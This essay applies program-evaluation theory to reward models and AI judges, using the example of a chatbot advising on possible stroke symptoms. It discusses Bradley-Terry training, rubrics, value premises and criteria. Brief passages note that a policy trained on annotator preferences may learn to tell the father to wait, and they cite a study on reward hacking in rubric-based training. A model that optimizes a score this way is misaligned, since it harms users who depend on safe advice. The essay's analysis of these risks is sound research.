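# What professional evaluation theory implies for reward models and AI judges

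## What an evaluative conclusion is, and what reward models and AI judges produce

A reward model is a machine-learning model that takes a piece of text, usually an answer from a language model, and returns a number for how good it is. An AI judge is a language model that follows written instructions to pick the better of two answers, give an answer a mark, or check it against a list. AI developers use reward models and AI judges to train and rank language models. Program evaluation is an older field whose practitioners assess things like job-training schemes, clinics and school curricula, often for the public bodies that pay for them. Its theorists have developed an account of what justifies concluding that such things are good. Both fields judge how good something is, but they have had very little contact with each other.

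Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her 68-year-old father slurred his words this morning and couldn't grip with his right hand. The symptoms passed after ten minutes and he feels fine, and she asks whether he should wait for his doctor's appointment on Monday. One possible answer, two sentences long, is that he should go to an emergency department today, because symptoms like these can be a warning of a stroke even when they clear up. Another answer, kind and well organized, explains several possible causes, covers blood pressure and sleep, includes a reminder to drink enough water, and concludes that he can wait until Monday because the symptoms have gone.

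A doctor would prefer the short answer, but that alone doesn't make it good. It omits what to do if the symptoms come back on the way to hospital and any warning against driving himself. A good answer may have to include those things, or getting him to hospital may be enough. Anyone who calls the short answer good has taken the second position and ought to be able to say why.

### Merit, worth and significance

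In *The Unruly Logic of Evaluation*, the philosopher Michael Scriven defines evaluation as "the process of determining merit, worth, or significance". He calls the thing being evaluated the "evaluand", which can be a clinic, a car or an answer to a medical question.

Merit is how good a thing is of its kind, apart from any particular user or setting. The evaluator Jane Davidson, whose encyclopedia entry UNITAR's *Merit* draws on, adds that evaluators determine merit by gathering data on performance, stating explicitly how valuable that performance is on each criterion, and combining the results. Worth is how valuable the thing is to particular people in a particular setting, costs included. A diver's watch can have great merit but little worth to someone who never goes near water, and a correct medical answer full of technical terms may be worth little to a frightened daughter. Significance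 is the broadest of the three terms. *Key Evaluation Checklist* (Scriven, 2004) uses "Overall Significance" as the heading for the stage at which an evaluator combines all the partial findings.

For much of the twentieth century, many social scientists thought they had no business reaching evaluative conclusions, because science established facts and no set of facts implied that anything was good. Clients still wanted to know whether their programs worked, so textbooks offered a substitute, which was to turn a program's goals into behavior that a test could measure and call the program a success if the participants passed. Scriven thinks this was an obvious mistake. Product testers for consumer magazines judge a car by what drivers need, whatever its makers intended. A program can reach its goals because they were set too low. The goals may also be immoral or irrelevant to the people the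 program serves, and the program may do damage that nobody thought to test for.

The substitute lacked a defended view of what matters. Scriven (1999) writes in *The Nature of Evaluation Part I* that an evaluative conclusion usually needs both factual premises, about what the evaluand is or does, and value premises, which come from sources such as ethics, law, professional standards or an assessment of people's needs. In the medical case, one factual premise is that the long answer tells the father to wait until Monday. A value premise is that advice about a possible stroke must get the patient to care in time. Neither premise yields a verdict alone, but together they give a strong reason to call the long answer bad, however kind its tone. Scriven's checklist describes this as the step from "What's So?" to "So What?".

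A complex evaluand can involve hundreds of premises of both kinds, and they often support different conclusions. Scriven calls the process of combining them synthesis. He considers it very different from the simple deduction and statistical inference more familiar in science.

### The general logic in four steps

The most cited outline of this reasoning comes from the evaluation theorist Deborah Fournier. In her dissertation, *Reasoning in Evaluation* (1993), she separated a general logic, which all approaches to evaluation share, from the working logics that vary in detail from one approach to another. MacDonald (2019), in *The overall evaluative conclusion as an element of evaluation practice*, sets out the general logic as Fournier stated it in 1995:

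1. Establish criteria of merit, the respects in which the evaluand can be better or worse.
2. Construct standards for each criterion, the levels of performance that count as excellent, acceptable or unacceptable.
3. Measure performance and compare it with the standards.
4. Synthesize the results into an overall judgment.

Buying a wristwatch shows how the steps fit together. *The Logic and Methodology of Checklists* (Scriven, 2000) lists as criteria accuracy, a readable dial, durability, comfort and a band that adjusts without a jeweler. The second step is to decide how much of each is enough, since the criteria can't be applied without that. For accuracy, Scriven sets a rough minimum of one minute's error a month, and suggests that a good watch by modern standards should lose or gain no more than a minute a year. For durability, the watch should survive a fall of four feet onto a wooden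 floor, or three feet onto tile. The third step is to test the watch by running it for some months, dropping it and trying to read it in the dark.

The buyer then has to combine the results, and may not know how. One watch keeps excellent time but is unreadable at night, and another loses twenty seconds a month but passes every other test. The choice depends on how much accuracy matters compared with night reading, and on whether some failures rule a watch out altogether. Scriven says the buyer needs a valid way to combine the evidence, and that finding one is no easier than getting the list of criteria or the test results.

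Other versions of the logic divide the steps differently. In MacDonald's summary, Davidson's version has six steps, because she makes the relative importance of the criteria its own step and separates the conclusion about each criterion from the conclusion about the whole. Her guide for UNICEF, as quoted by BetterEvaluation, a website for evaluators, describes the standards as definitions of "how good is good". The phrase helps distinguish a standard, such as a minute a year, from a criterion, such as accuracy.

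The four steps are the dominant norm in evaluation theory, but evaluators don't always follow them. MacDonald cites a study by Hurteau, Houle and Mongiat of 40 program evaluation reports, only half of which went beyond presenting evidence to make a judgment. None described how the information had led to the judgment. A New Zealand study found evaluative conclusions in 24 of 30 public-sector reports, and 13 of those 24 based their conclusions on criteria or other points of comparison that the report defined. Some evaluators also reject parts of the scheme on principle, notably Robert Stake, who favors holistic judgment grounded in experience.

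One reason to make the steps explicit is that other people can then find mistakes. The evaluator Julian King argues in *Criteria and standards* that every judgment of value uses criteria and standards, whether or not the person judging can name them. Someone who buys shoes on a whim still buys them for the fit, the brand and the price. Leaving these criteria unstated is fine for shoes, but when a judgment affects other people's lives, King thinks the evaluator should write the criteria and standards down in advance and take them from the people whose values are at stake. A critic can then point to the exact step that seems wrong, such as doubtful evidence or a standard set too low. The daughter's two answers need this scrutiny more than the shoes do.

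### How a reward model gets its numbers

A language model first learns to predict text, and further training shapes how it answers questions. When a task has a checkable result, as in much of mathematics and programming, developers can reward the model for getting it right. For the many requests that have no such result, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses people's choices between answers. Nathan Lambert's textbook, the RLHF Book, divides RLHF into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow users' questions. They then collect people's preferences and train a reward model on them. Finally, they optimize the language model by sampling its answers and rating each with the reward model.

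The preferences usually come from annotators who read a prompt and two answers and say which answer is better. They compare answers because people can often tell which of two is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves. Some annotators also rate how much better it is. Those for Anthropic's early Claude models used an eight-point scale with no option for a tie, while other scales have a neutral middle. Lambert explains in *On “Preferences” and Preference Data* that nearly everyone reduces these ratings to a chosen answer and a rejected one before training. An annotator who found the Monday answer slightly worse and one who found it dangerous would then produce the same record.

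To turn these records into scores, developers rely on a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Suppose A and B are two answers to the same prompt, and the reward model gives them scores r(A) and r(B) in light of that prompt. The probability that an annotator picks A is P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where the function sigmoid(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the probability is one half. If A scores one point more than B, the probability is about 0.73, and if A scores three points more, it is about 0.95.

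The reward model is typically a language model with its usual output replaced by a small component that returns a single number. Before training, these numbers are close to meaningless. Training adjusts the model's parameters to make the recorded choices more probable under the formula. The usual penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gave to the answer people chose. Suppose the short medical answer scores 1.2 and the long one 0.2. If the annotator chose the short answer, the penalty is about 0.31. If the annotator chose the long one, the penalty is about 1.31, and training changes the parameters more, to narrow the gap between the scores or reverse their order. Only the gap enters the formula, so adding 100 to every score would not change the probabilities or penalties.

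Nobody has to list a criterion at any point in this procedure. Annotators may work from written instructions (OpenAI's for its InstructGPT model ran to several pages on helpful, truthful and harmless answers), but the reward model learns only from their choices. Lambert points out that the resulting number compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length, along with the annotators' psychology and culture and the interface they used. This leaves open whether a prediction of what people prefer is a judgment of quality at all.

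The language model being trained is called the policy. It writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm changes the policy to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. This process can repeat for a very large number of answers that no person ever reads. If the annotators preferred long, reassuring replies, the reward model may well have learned that preference, and training will then shift the policy toward telling people they can wait until Monday.

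Developers can also use a reward model to pick out the best answers for further training, or to choose among several candidate answers just before the user sees one (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, 2025). Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, do without a separate reward model and adjust the policy directly on the recorded preference pairs. Newer reward model designs have multiplied, but as of February 2026 models that return a single number were still the standard in RLHF, according to *Open Rubric System* (2026).

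### AI judges

*A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) defines its subject as the use of large language models to evaluate objects, actions or decisions "based on predefined rules, criteria, or preferences". This definition covers graders, critics, verifiers and reward models. Conversely, Zhong and colleagues count a general language model prompted to judge answers as a kind of reward model, which they call generative because it gives its verdict as text. In practice, the difference that matters is often how the verdict is used, and a judge whose scores are used in training serves as a reward model.

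The simplest AI judge compares two answers. Its prompt contains the question, both answers and an instruction to name the better one, perhaps after giving reasons. Some systems skip the written verdict and use the probability that the model assigns to the letter "A" as the score. A judge can also score a single answer, for instance from 1 to 10. If the developer describes what earns a 4 or an 8, the judge has something like a standard to apply. Without that description, the meaning of an 8 depends on the model's training.

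A rubric changes the task more. In AI training, a rubric is usually a checklist for one prompt, with a weight on each item. For the stroke question, the items might be whether the answer sends the father to emergency care today, whether it explains that symptoms which clear up can still be a warning, and whether it reminds him to drink water. The judge decides whether the answer meets each item, and a separate formula adds up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows how much that formula can matter. In the clinical scoring it examines, a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care earned as many points as a reminder to stay hydrated.

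Evaluators use the word "rubric" differently from AI researchers. For Scriven, a rubric is a set of standards covering all the grades, such as a statement of what earns an A, a B and so on. King's rubrics are tables with criteria along one side and levels of performance along the other. Rubrics in AI generally have only two levels per item, met or not met.

*Codifying the Judge* (July 2026) describes three established uses of AI judges in training: labeling pairs of answers in place of human annotators, supplying the data from which developers train reward models, and scoring a model's work against rubrics during reinforcement learning. In the paper's own system, PAJAMA, a language model writes its judging criteria as small computer programs, and a statistical model combines their outputs into one verdict. Cases where the programs give no clear verdict go to an ordinary AI judge. On RewardBench,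 a test of reward models, a reward model trained on the programs' labels beat one trained on a commercial language model's preferences, at a fiftieth of the cost in paid model calls. Criteria written as code are about as explicit as criteria can be, but a short program can capture only some of what makes a medical answer good.

Outside training, judges score models in tests, and the results go to a developer or onto a leaderboard. The same judge can be used in both training and testing. It is hard to establish how the largest companies mix human labels, reward models and judges because, as Lambert notes, industrial RLHF is closed to outsiders.

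*Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) describes single-number reward models as leaders on the standard tests, but with opaque scores that are prone to surface bias. Judges that write out their reasons are easier to interpret but less consistent from run to run. Rubric-based systems fall between the two, and the one this paper introduces reports which rubric items counted toward a score and how much each contributed. *Open Rubric System* takes a similar approach. It keeps the principles in a document that people can edit, has the judge compare two answers criterion by criterion, and combines the comparisons outside the model.

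### Which steps are open to view

That last design comes close to what Fournier asked for in 1995, though it apparently doesn't draw on her work. No published work seems to apply her general logic, or Scriven's account, as a whole to reward models or AI judges. The closest papers cover part of this subject. Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that research on reward models has lost touch with research on evaluation metrics, the automatic measures that computer scientists use to score translations and summaries. Citations between the two fields made up fewer than 10 percent of the papers cited. As a result, researchers can overlook useful tools. On a hard set of English-to-Chinese translations, a small metric from 2022 picked the version that people had rated higher 86 percent of the time, against 80 percent for GPT-4o. GPT-4o did much better on translation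 from Chinese, so the small metric isn't better in general. Gehrmann connects reward models to computational linguistics but not to program evaluation.

*LLJ Cards* (2026) comes closer to professional evaluation. It proposes that users of AI judges document the concept they mean to measure, the explicit criteria that stand for it, and what those criteria may miss. It recommends that they draw on earlier work by evaluation experts and explain how they validated any criteria of their own. It also warns against letting the judge's abilities determine what a study measures. An evaluator would recognize this as careful work on the first of Fournier's steps.

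The table below applies all four steps. The comparison is an inference from the two literatures. "Explicit" means that someone outside the system can inspect the step. A step that isn't explicit may still happen in some form inside the model, as King would expect. An explicit step can also be a bad one, such as a checklist that gives a glass of water the same weight as an ambulance.

| System | Criteria | Standards | Performance against standards | Synthesis |
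|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model with a single score | No; annotators' instructions may list some | No | No | No; one learned number |
| AI judge that compares two answers | If the prompt lists them | No; the other answer is the yardstick | No, though it may give reasons for its choice | Rarely |
| AI judge that marks from 1 to 10 | If the prompt lists them | Only if the prompt says what each mark means | Sometimes, in written reasons | Rarely |
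| AI judge with a rubric | Yes | Partly; met or not met for each item | Yes, item by item | Yes, usually a weighted sum |

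## Whether a predicted preference is a judgment of quality

When a reward model scores the short answer about the stroke above the long one, most people would take this to mean that the short answer is better. What the score predicts, though, is which answer annotators would choose. The gap between the two claims is easiest to see in steps:

1. Developers fit a reward model to predict which of two answers annotators chose.
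2. "Annotators would choose answer A" is a claim of fact about annotators.
3. "Answer A is better" doesn't follow from that fact without a further premise about value, for example that what these annotators choose is better.
4. Developers who use the score as a reward rely on some such premise.

The argument combines Scriven's account of value premises with what AI researchers have written about reward models. No single source sets it out in this form, and all four steps are open to challenge.

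Step 1 is a fair description of training with the Bradley-Terry formula, but not of everything that scores answers. An AI judge, for instance, gives its verdict in evaluative terms, whether or not the verdict is sound. The reward model's prediction is also hypothetical, because no annotator has seen the answers that the policy writes in training. At best, it predicts what annotators would have chosen if asked. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) points out that such choices can depend on circumstances, since annotators' preferences may shift as they label many examples in a row and the way a screen displays the options can influence what they choose.

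Step 2 may seem to understate what annotators do. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) notes that developers ask annotators how well an answer follows the user's instructions, or whether it is harmless, and rarely ask what they would personally like. The replies are what the paper calls "goodness-of-a-kind" judgments, so the records contain thousands of small evaluations.

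An annotator's judgment that A is better is still a fact about the annotator, so the step holds. But some people's judgments are good evidence of quality. If ten stroke doctors would call the short answer better, the only missing premise is that stroke doctors can recognize good advice about strokes, which few people would dispute. The same premise is much more doubtful for annotators with no medical training and a few minutes per question. Lambert and colleagues also ask whether paid annotators follow their written instructions or fall back on their own values.

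### Scriven's types of value claim

Scriven distinguishes several types of value claim, because each needs different evidence and supports different conclusions. These distinctions help identify what sort of premise would fill the gap in step 3.

Scriven argues that although a preference belongs to a person, whether the person has it is an ordinary question of fact. If a man says he prefers classic literature to contemporary fiction, his bookshelves and his choice of films should usually show it. Scriven also rejects the common view that all value claims are like preferences and therefore subjective. Many value claims, such as that reliability counts in a car's favor, don't report anyone's preferences.

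Market value has a legal definition and a procedure for checking it, but it can differ from what Scriven calls real value. A property adviser may agree that a house would sell for the asking price but still call it overpriced, because a better house is available for less. Professional evaluators try to determine real value, drawing partly on public values, which may be legal, ethical, scientific or professional. They appeal to these when a conclusion has to be acceptable to more than one person, for instance when public money funds a program. Standards make a public value specific. For example, a safety rule may require a fire extinguisher within five feet of each machine operator.

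In the stroke case, a claim about preferences might be that most annotators like the longer answer. Getting stroke patients to treatment quickly is a public value. A standard might be that any answer to a question like the daughter's must recommend emergency care the same day.

Scriven ranks preferences as the least important of these types for professional evaluation, yet he also calls them extremely important in its logic. Both can be true because a preference can be essential to a conclusion that applies to only some people. An adviser who recommends a car has to know what the buyer wants, and those wants can be the main value premise for the conclusion that this car is best, but only for that buyer and people with the same wants. Similarly, a reward model's prediction can support the claim that an answer suits people who share these annotators' preferences. That may be all a developer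 needs when the question is how formal a birthday message should sound. It isn't enough for the stroke question, because the daughter needs her father to be safe whatever style of answer she likes.

Step 3 has exceptions. Scriven observes that in some contexts a plain fact already amounts to an evaluation, as when someone breaks the world record for the hundred meters. Similarly, if a user wants a joke that will make ordinary readers laugh, predicting which joke ordinary readers would pick comes very close to judging which one is better.

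### Whether facts can support a value claim

Step 3 seems to rest on the principle that facts alone can't show something to be good, the same principle that kept many social scientists from evaluating anything. Lambert and colleagues call this principle, usually traced to the philosopher David Hume, "Hume's guillotine" when they discuss theories that infer people's preferences from their choices. They also cite the economist Amartya Sen on the difference between asking what I want and asking whether X is better than Y. Scriven thinks the principle is false, and if he is right, step 3 needs other support.

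Scriven takes his counterexample from the philosopher John Searle. Jones's promise to repay his debt to Smith is an observable fact, and it follows that Jones should repay it. This conclusion is warranted because promises create obligations, which Scriven considers true by definition. He adds that science would collapse without evaluative conclusions, because scientists constantly judge the quality of data, instruments, experimental designs and theories. Astronomy differs from astrology essentially in the quality of its data and inference.

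Scriven also argues that "good" refers to the list of criteria for whatever kind of thing is in question. We learn the word by learning what makes a good apple, a good clinic and so on for a thousand kinds of thing. This is his reply to the philosopher G. E. Moore, who had argued that nobody could define "good" in terms of natural properties. Scriven's answer is that nobody learns the word from such a definition. A good apple has no worms or bruises, although the definition of an apple doesn't mention worms. Similarly, knowing what a clinic is tells you little about the equipment a good one needs, and that equipment changes as medicine advances.

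If this is correct, facts about an answer can support a conclusion about its quality. For example, the long answer is bad medical advice because it tells the father to wait until Monday. But being the answer that annotators would choose isn't one of the things that make medical advice good, so Step 3 still holds without Hume's principle. Facts about annotators don't establish quality on their own, because the meaning of "good medical advice" doesn't connect it with annotators' choices in the way that the meaning of "promise" connects it with "obligation". Someone has to supply that connection and defend it.

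Critics could say that the promise example relies on an unstated value premise. An anthropologist can report that a society treats promises as binding without believing that anyone there ought to keep one. To conclude that Jones should pay, it seems we have to endorse the practice of promising as well as understand the word. Evaluators can accept this criticism, since they are prepared to state their value premises anyway.

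The account of "good" is more open to objection. Everyone agrees that worms make an apple worse, but two people who know what a medical answer is may still disagree about whether comforting a frightened daughter is part of a good one, and the meaning of the word won't settle it. Disagreements on moral questions are deeper. The philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argue, in a paper that the research group MINT summarizes in *Moral Disagreement and the Limits of AI Value Alignment* (2025), that where people reasonably disagree, RLHF gives a model's controversial answers neither enough justification nor political legitimacy. They object to crowdsourcing moral judgments and to training a model on a written list of principles for the same reason.

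### Evaluation as prediction

Another objection to the argument is that prediction and evaluation are not so different. Burden (2024), in *Evaluating AI Evaluation*, argues that when we call a system fit for purpose, we are predicting that it will perform acceptably on future tasks. Universities use standardized tests because they expect the scores to predict how well applicants will do once admitted. If evaluation is a form of prediction, we can hardly criticize reward models for making predictions.

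Burden writes about whole AI systems, but the point also applies to single answers. A doctor who calls the short answer good expects it to get people like the father to hospital. It also matters little that a reward model's inner workings are obscure. Scriven points out that people evaluated aspirin for fifty years without any idea how it worked. They could do so because they saw what it did to patients.

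The problem with the reward model is that it predicts an annotator's choice, made after reading the answer but before anyone has acted on it. Burden wants to predict performance in use, and the word "acceptably" already implies a standard. The long answer could please almost every reader and still lead a man who is about to have a stroke to stay at home.

Burden also wants evidence that a test measures what it is supposed to measure and that the results hold outside the test. A developer could try to provide this evidence by showing that the answers annotators prefer also lead more patients to get care in time. That result would support the missing premise, but the developer would still be making a value judgment in choosing to predict timely care over, say, how calm the daughter feels.

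### The view that a reward model is only a training signal

Many engineers would object to step 4. They see a reward model's number as a tool for changing a policy, not a judgment that an answer is good. Reinforcement learning offers some support for this view. Developers sometimes reward a system for intermediate steps that have no value in themselves because the extra rewards help it learn, and nobody takes those rewards as judgments of quality. Lambert and colleagues likewise treat the reward model as a target for optimization "rather than an accurate representation of human values". They report that the field considers a reward model good when it is good for the task that comes after it, but they would like developers to say more about what such a model should and shouldn't encode.

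The objection is right that a number is not an assertion. But developers choose the signal, and they need some reason to expect that raising the score will improve the policy's answers. Lambert and colleagues write that RLHF inherited from earlier work the assumption that a higher reward corresponds to better behavior. Reinforcement learning developed around games and control problems, where success usually has a clear definition. The assumption is fairly safe in a game whose score records who is winning, but it needs to be justified when the policy gives advice about strokes.

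A developer might reply that if tests show the finished policy gives good advice, the reward model needs no separate defense. That seems fair, but the judgment of quality then has to come from the tests, and if those only count which answers people prefer, the premise linking preference to quality is still missing. The training-signal view also doesn't fit every use of reward models. When a developer uses one to choose which of several answers a user will see, there may be no further training, and the highest-scoring answer is treated as the best.

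### Standards in place of preferences

Alignment research tries to make AI systems act in accordance with human values. Li (2026) observes in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* that alignment strategies tend to treat preferences as concrete manifestations of values, so that a machine aligned with people's preferences counts as aligned with their values.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call this outlook preferentist, and they mainly object that preferences contain too little information. A preference ranks two options without the reason for the ranking. It may record a liking, a disposition to choose, or a considered judgment. People construct their preferences from reasons, and from concepts such as honesty, helpfulness and health that both describe and evaluate. A model that has learned only the ranking may extend it to new cases in ways the person would reject. For example, an annotator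 who picked a long answer because it covered the dangerous possibilities wouldn't want the reward model to favor length for its own sake.

Concepts like these are also hard to reduce to visible features of a text. Judging whether an answer is helpful requires working out what the person was trying to do and whether the answer brought them closer to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modeling human decisions in three stages. People first evaluate the options under each concept separately, then weigh those evaluations against each other, which may leave some options unranked, and finally decide. These stages look much like Fournier's general logic, but they describe how people make choices, while Fournier was explaining how to justify a conclusion.

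The paper proposes aligning each AI system with standards that suit its social role instead of with preferences. Everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant, which doesn't assume it knows what the user wants, respects the user's values, leaves hard choices to the user, and may refuse to help harm others.

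Preferences would still be useful information. Suppose developers ask people whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. Their answers are decent evidence of what they would enjoy, but don't show that such a model would be good once legal and moral considerations are included.

The proposal leaves room for RLHF. Annotators already judge answers for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think that RLHF in practice teaches models an approximation of such standards, and that its developers misdescribe what they are doing. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept single-number rewards for narrow jobs like buying groceries or solving math homework, where people can usually say how much money quality is worth or how much detail a correct solution needs.

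Even if the way to a good assistant is more training on human judgments, as the paper proposes, the choice of target would change what counts as a mistake. Suppose annotators prefer the Monday answer and a reward model predicts this. The model is right if the target is what annotators prefer, but if the target is good medical advice, both the model and the annotators are wrong.

### When neither answer is better

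Ruth Chang, a philosopher who holds Oxford's chair of jurisprudence, agrees that preferences differ from values. According to Cheng's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, which covers a talk Chang gave in February 2025, Chang thinks AI design rests on two mistakes about values. Designers assume they can achieve an evaluative goal through a non-evaluative proxy. For example, a hiring program might look for the best candidate by matching applications to the CVs of current staff, and so mark people down for being demographically different from those staff. Designers also assume that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

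In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes a fourth possibility, which she calls parity. Options on a par are comparable, but neither is better and they aren't equally good. Typically each is better in some respects, as with a career in medicine and one in architecture. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) describes a standard test for such cases, which is to improve one option slightly and see whether that settles the choice. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French forces and staying with his elderly mother. If the two options had been equally good, a slightly better chance of being useful in the war would have settled the matter, but it seems clear that it wouldn't have.

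A reward model that gives each answer a single score can't represent parity, because two scores must be either equal or one higher than the other. Suppose two answers both send the father to hospital today. One has clearer instructions for the journey, the other does more to calm his daughter, and both score 1.2. If a mildly useful sentence raises the first answer's score to 1.3, the model now ranks it above the second, though the two may still be on a par. Even a perfect record of preferences wouldn't solve this problem if developers then converted it into such scores.

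As a remedy, Chang proposes that machines recognize hard choices and hand them to people. She doesn't think a coin toss is enough. She argues that by committing to one option, people give themselves new reasons to favor it. A machine might predict the commitment correctly, but unless the person actually makes it, those reasons don't exist and the machine's values drift away from the person's.

In *Ruth Chang* (2026), an interviewer for the student newspaper Cherwell suggested that this would matter only in hard cases. Chang responded by comparing the machine to well-meaning parents who pick their child's career, spouse and city. The choices need not be bad, but the child ends up as the person the parents wanted.

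She also wants small, specialized systems that work with evaluative information directly. Oxford Faculty of Law's *The Parity Model* describes a one-year project, led by her, to build simplified "toy" versions. In recruitment, such a system would flag the choice between two candidates as hard and prompt the hiring committee to say which values matter most. The abstract of her August 2026 lecture, the McCusker Institute's *Artificial intelligence and value alignment*, mentions work on rule-based versions and versions that use language models.

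Wang accepts that hard choices exist but objects on several grounds to how Chang applies the idea to AI. Chang doesn't say which kind of system she means, and a good language model can already tell a user that a choice is hard and explain why. People have long let ordinary software make decisions without demanding that it recognize hard cases. Bringing in a person can also defeat the purpose of automation, and would certainly do so for a reward model that scores millions of answers. Wang also thinks an arbitrary pick is sometimes fine, such as tossing a coin between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona. Choosing between two sound answers to the daughter's question may be more like that than like the dilemma of Sartre's student.

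Wang suggests using several reward models, each weighting the objectives in a different but defensible way. If every model scores the same option highest, the system ranks it first. If the models disagree, the choice is hard, and a small improvement to one option usually won't make them agree. This differs from averaging over uncertainty, because Wang doesn't assume that there is a single right set of weights. Wang hasn't tried to build such a system. Anyone who did would have to decide which sets of weights are defensible, and annotators' choices alone can't settle that.

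## Where the criteria come from and what they leave out

Evaluators need a list of criteria before they can assign weights, and they have a procedure for making one. As Scriven describes it, the evaluator breaks down the idea of a good clinic, or a good policy on drunk driving, into the qualities that make it good. Users' needs determine which qualities count. The evaluator then ties each quality to an indicator that an investigator can observe.

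For the daughter's question, the procedure might start with what she and her father need. He needs treatment in time if he is about to have a stroke, and she needs to know how urgent this is and what to do. A good answer therefore gets the urgency right, gives a reason strong enough to persuade a man who feels fine to act, and includes instructions she can follow. A layperson could work out these criteria, but it probably takes a doctor to add that symptoms which clear up can still be a warning, or that he shouldn't drive himself. The last step is to replace "gets the urgency right" with something a reader can check, such as "tells him to go to an emergency department today".

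That last step replaces what matters, whether the father goes, with an indicator that records only the words in the answer. An answer could pass even if it put the advice in its ninth paragraph, after eight on blood pressure and sleep.

### Evaluating a program without its goals

Scriven gives several reasons not to judge a program by its stated goals. The goals may be too modest or irrelevant, and an excellent program can miss its goals because its managers set them too high. A program can also reach its goals at far too great a cost, or when another program would have done the same for less. Its side effects can outweigh what it achieves, as when a job-training scheme meets its placement target by turning away the applicants who most need help.

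In Scriven's view, goals are for planning and managing. An evaluator should find out how the program affected people, including those it failed to reach, whether or not anyone intended those effects. The evaluator should then consider the cost, the alternatives and whether the means were acceptable. He thinks goals became the standard for evaluation because the managers and planners who paid for most early program evaluations mainly wanted to know whether they had met their goals.

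In 1972 he introduced an alternative, goal-free evaluation, in which the evaluator deliberately avoids learning the program's goals and tries to discover what the program is actually doing. His former student Youker writes in *Scriven's Goal-Free Evaluation* (2024) that Scriven got the idea from the product testers at Consumer Reports magazine. Youker reduces the method to four steps. The evaluator picks out, without reference to the goals, the effects worth examining, establishes what happened, works out whether the program caused it, and decides how far each effect is good, bad or neutral.

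Scriven took the criteria for the fourth step from the needs of the people affected. The evaluation scholar Evert Vedung dropped the study of needs to save time, and Youker also considers it unnecessary. Without it, though, evaluators have to rely on their own sense of good and bad, which they don't have to write down.

Few evaluators use the method on purpose. Youker says that most treat it as rhetoric, or as a reminder to set better goals. Occasionally evaluators have no choice but to use it. In 2005, anonymous donors offered to make college free for graduates of the public schools in Kalamazoo, Michigan, but refused to state their goals publicly, so anyone who evaluates the scheme has to work without stated goals.

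In *Who Needs Goals?*, Youker, Zielinski and colleagues (2016) compared goal-based and goal-free evaluation. Two teams of graduate students evaluated the same day of training, at which occupational therapy students taught summer camp staff how to feed, dress and move campers with disabilities. One team worked from the program's goals. The course instructor screened the information that reached the other team, so it never learned the goals. The goal-based team judged the training on safety, the trainers' competence, efficient organization, comprehensiveness, and how well the staff retained and applied what they had learned. The goal-free team asked whether the training was understandable, educational, organized, approachable, flexible and applicable. In its report, the goal-free team credited the trainers with adapting to an unexpected situation with a gait belt, a strap for steadying someone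 who has trouble walking.

The 30 trainers, who had to use the findings to plan future sessions, rated the goal-free report slightly higher, at 2.00 against 1.91 on a scale from −3 to 3, but the difference was not statistically significant. In a group discussion afterward, 14 of 26 preferred the goal-based report and nine preferred the goal-free one. One trainer complained that the goal-free results "seem to focus on minor details, not actual goals". Several noticed that the two teams had reached much the same conclusions. The study can't show which approach is better, because the evaluators were students and they evaluated only one day of training.

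### How AI developers get their criteria

Developers who train or test a language model against a rubric can ask experts to write it. OpenAI did this for HealthBench, its test of how well models handle health conversations. Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench* reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries took part. The physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation. The National Law Review counts 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, or about ten per conversation. The conversations cover seven themes, including emergency referrals, where the daughter's question would belong.

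*Comparing Criteria Development Across Domain Experts, Lay Users, and Models* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) shows what experts add. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, lay users who had used such services, and GPT-4o wrote criteria for the same requests. On a question about breakfast cereal and blood sugar, one dietitian wanted the answer to recommend cereals with less than 20 percent of the daily value for added sugars and at least 10 percent for fiber and protein. GPT-4o wrote that the explanation "includes potential cereal substitutions". The dietitian's criterion contains a standard, while GPT-4o mostly turned words from the request into criteria. The lay users cared more about layout and plain language. GPT-4o included one criterion that the teachers and lay users had missed, whether an explanation suited the student's grade level.

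The participants then read three answers to each request and could revise their lists. The dietitians' lists grew from an average of 22 criteria to 26 across the three requests. Some additions filled real gaps, such as when an expert noticed that the answers didn't mention allergens. Others just repeated what the answers said. After reading an answer that recommended staying hydrated, GPT-4o added a criterion that answers should do so. Szymanski and colleagues compare this to overfitting, in which a model learns the quirks of its examples.

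Experts are expensive, so developers also have models write the criteria. RubricHub is a large collection of rubrics that models generated from reference answers (examples of a good reply). Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used it in a training experiment in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Another method, OpenRubrics, generates criteria from pairs of preferred and rejected answers and keeps those consistent with the recorded preferences, according to Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) in *The Coverage Selection Gap*.

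Both shortcuts seem likely to leave gaps. A reference answer shows what to include but not which mistakes to avoid. Criteria inferred from preferences make the annotators' apparent reasons easier to inspect than a single score does. But if the annotators liked soothing answers, a criterion such as "reassures the user" will pass the filter, and the rubric will have the same fault as the preferences.

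### What models miss when they write the list

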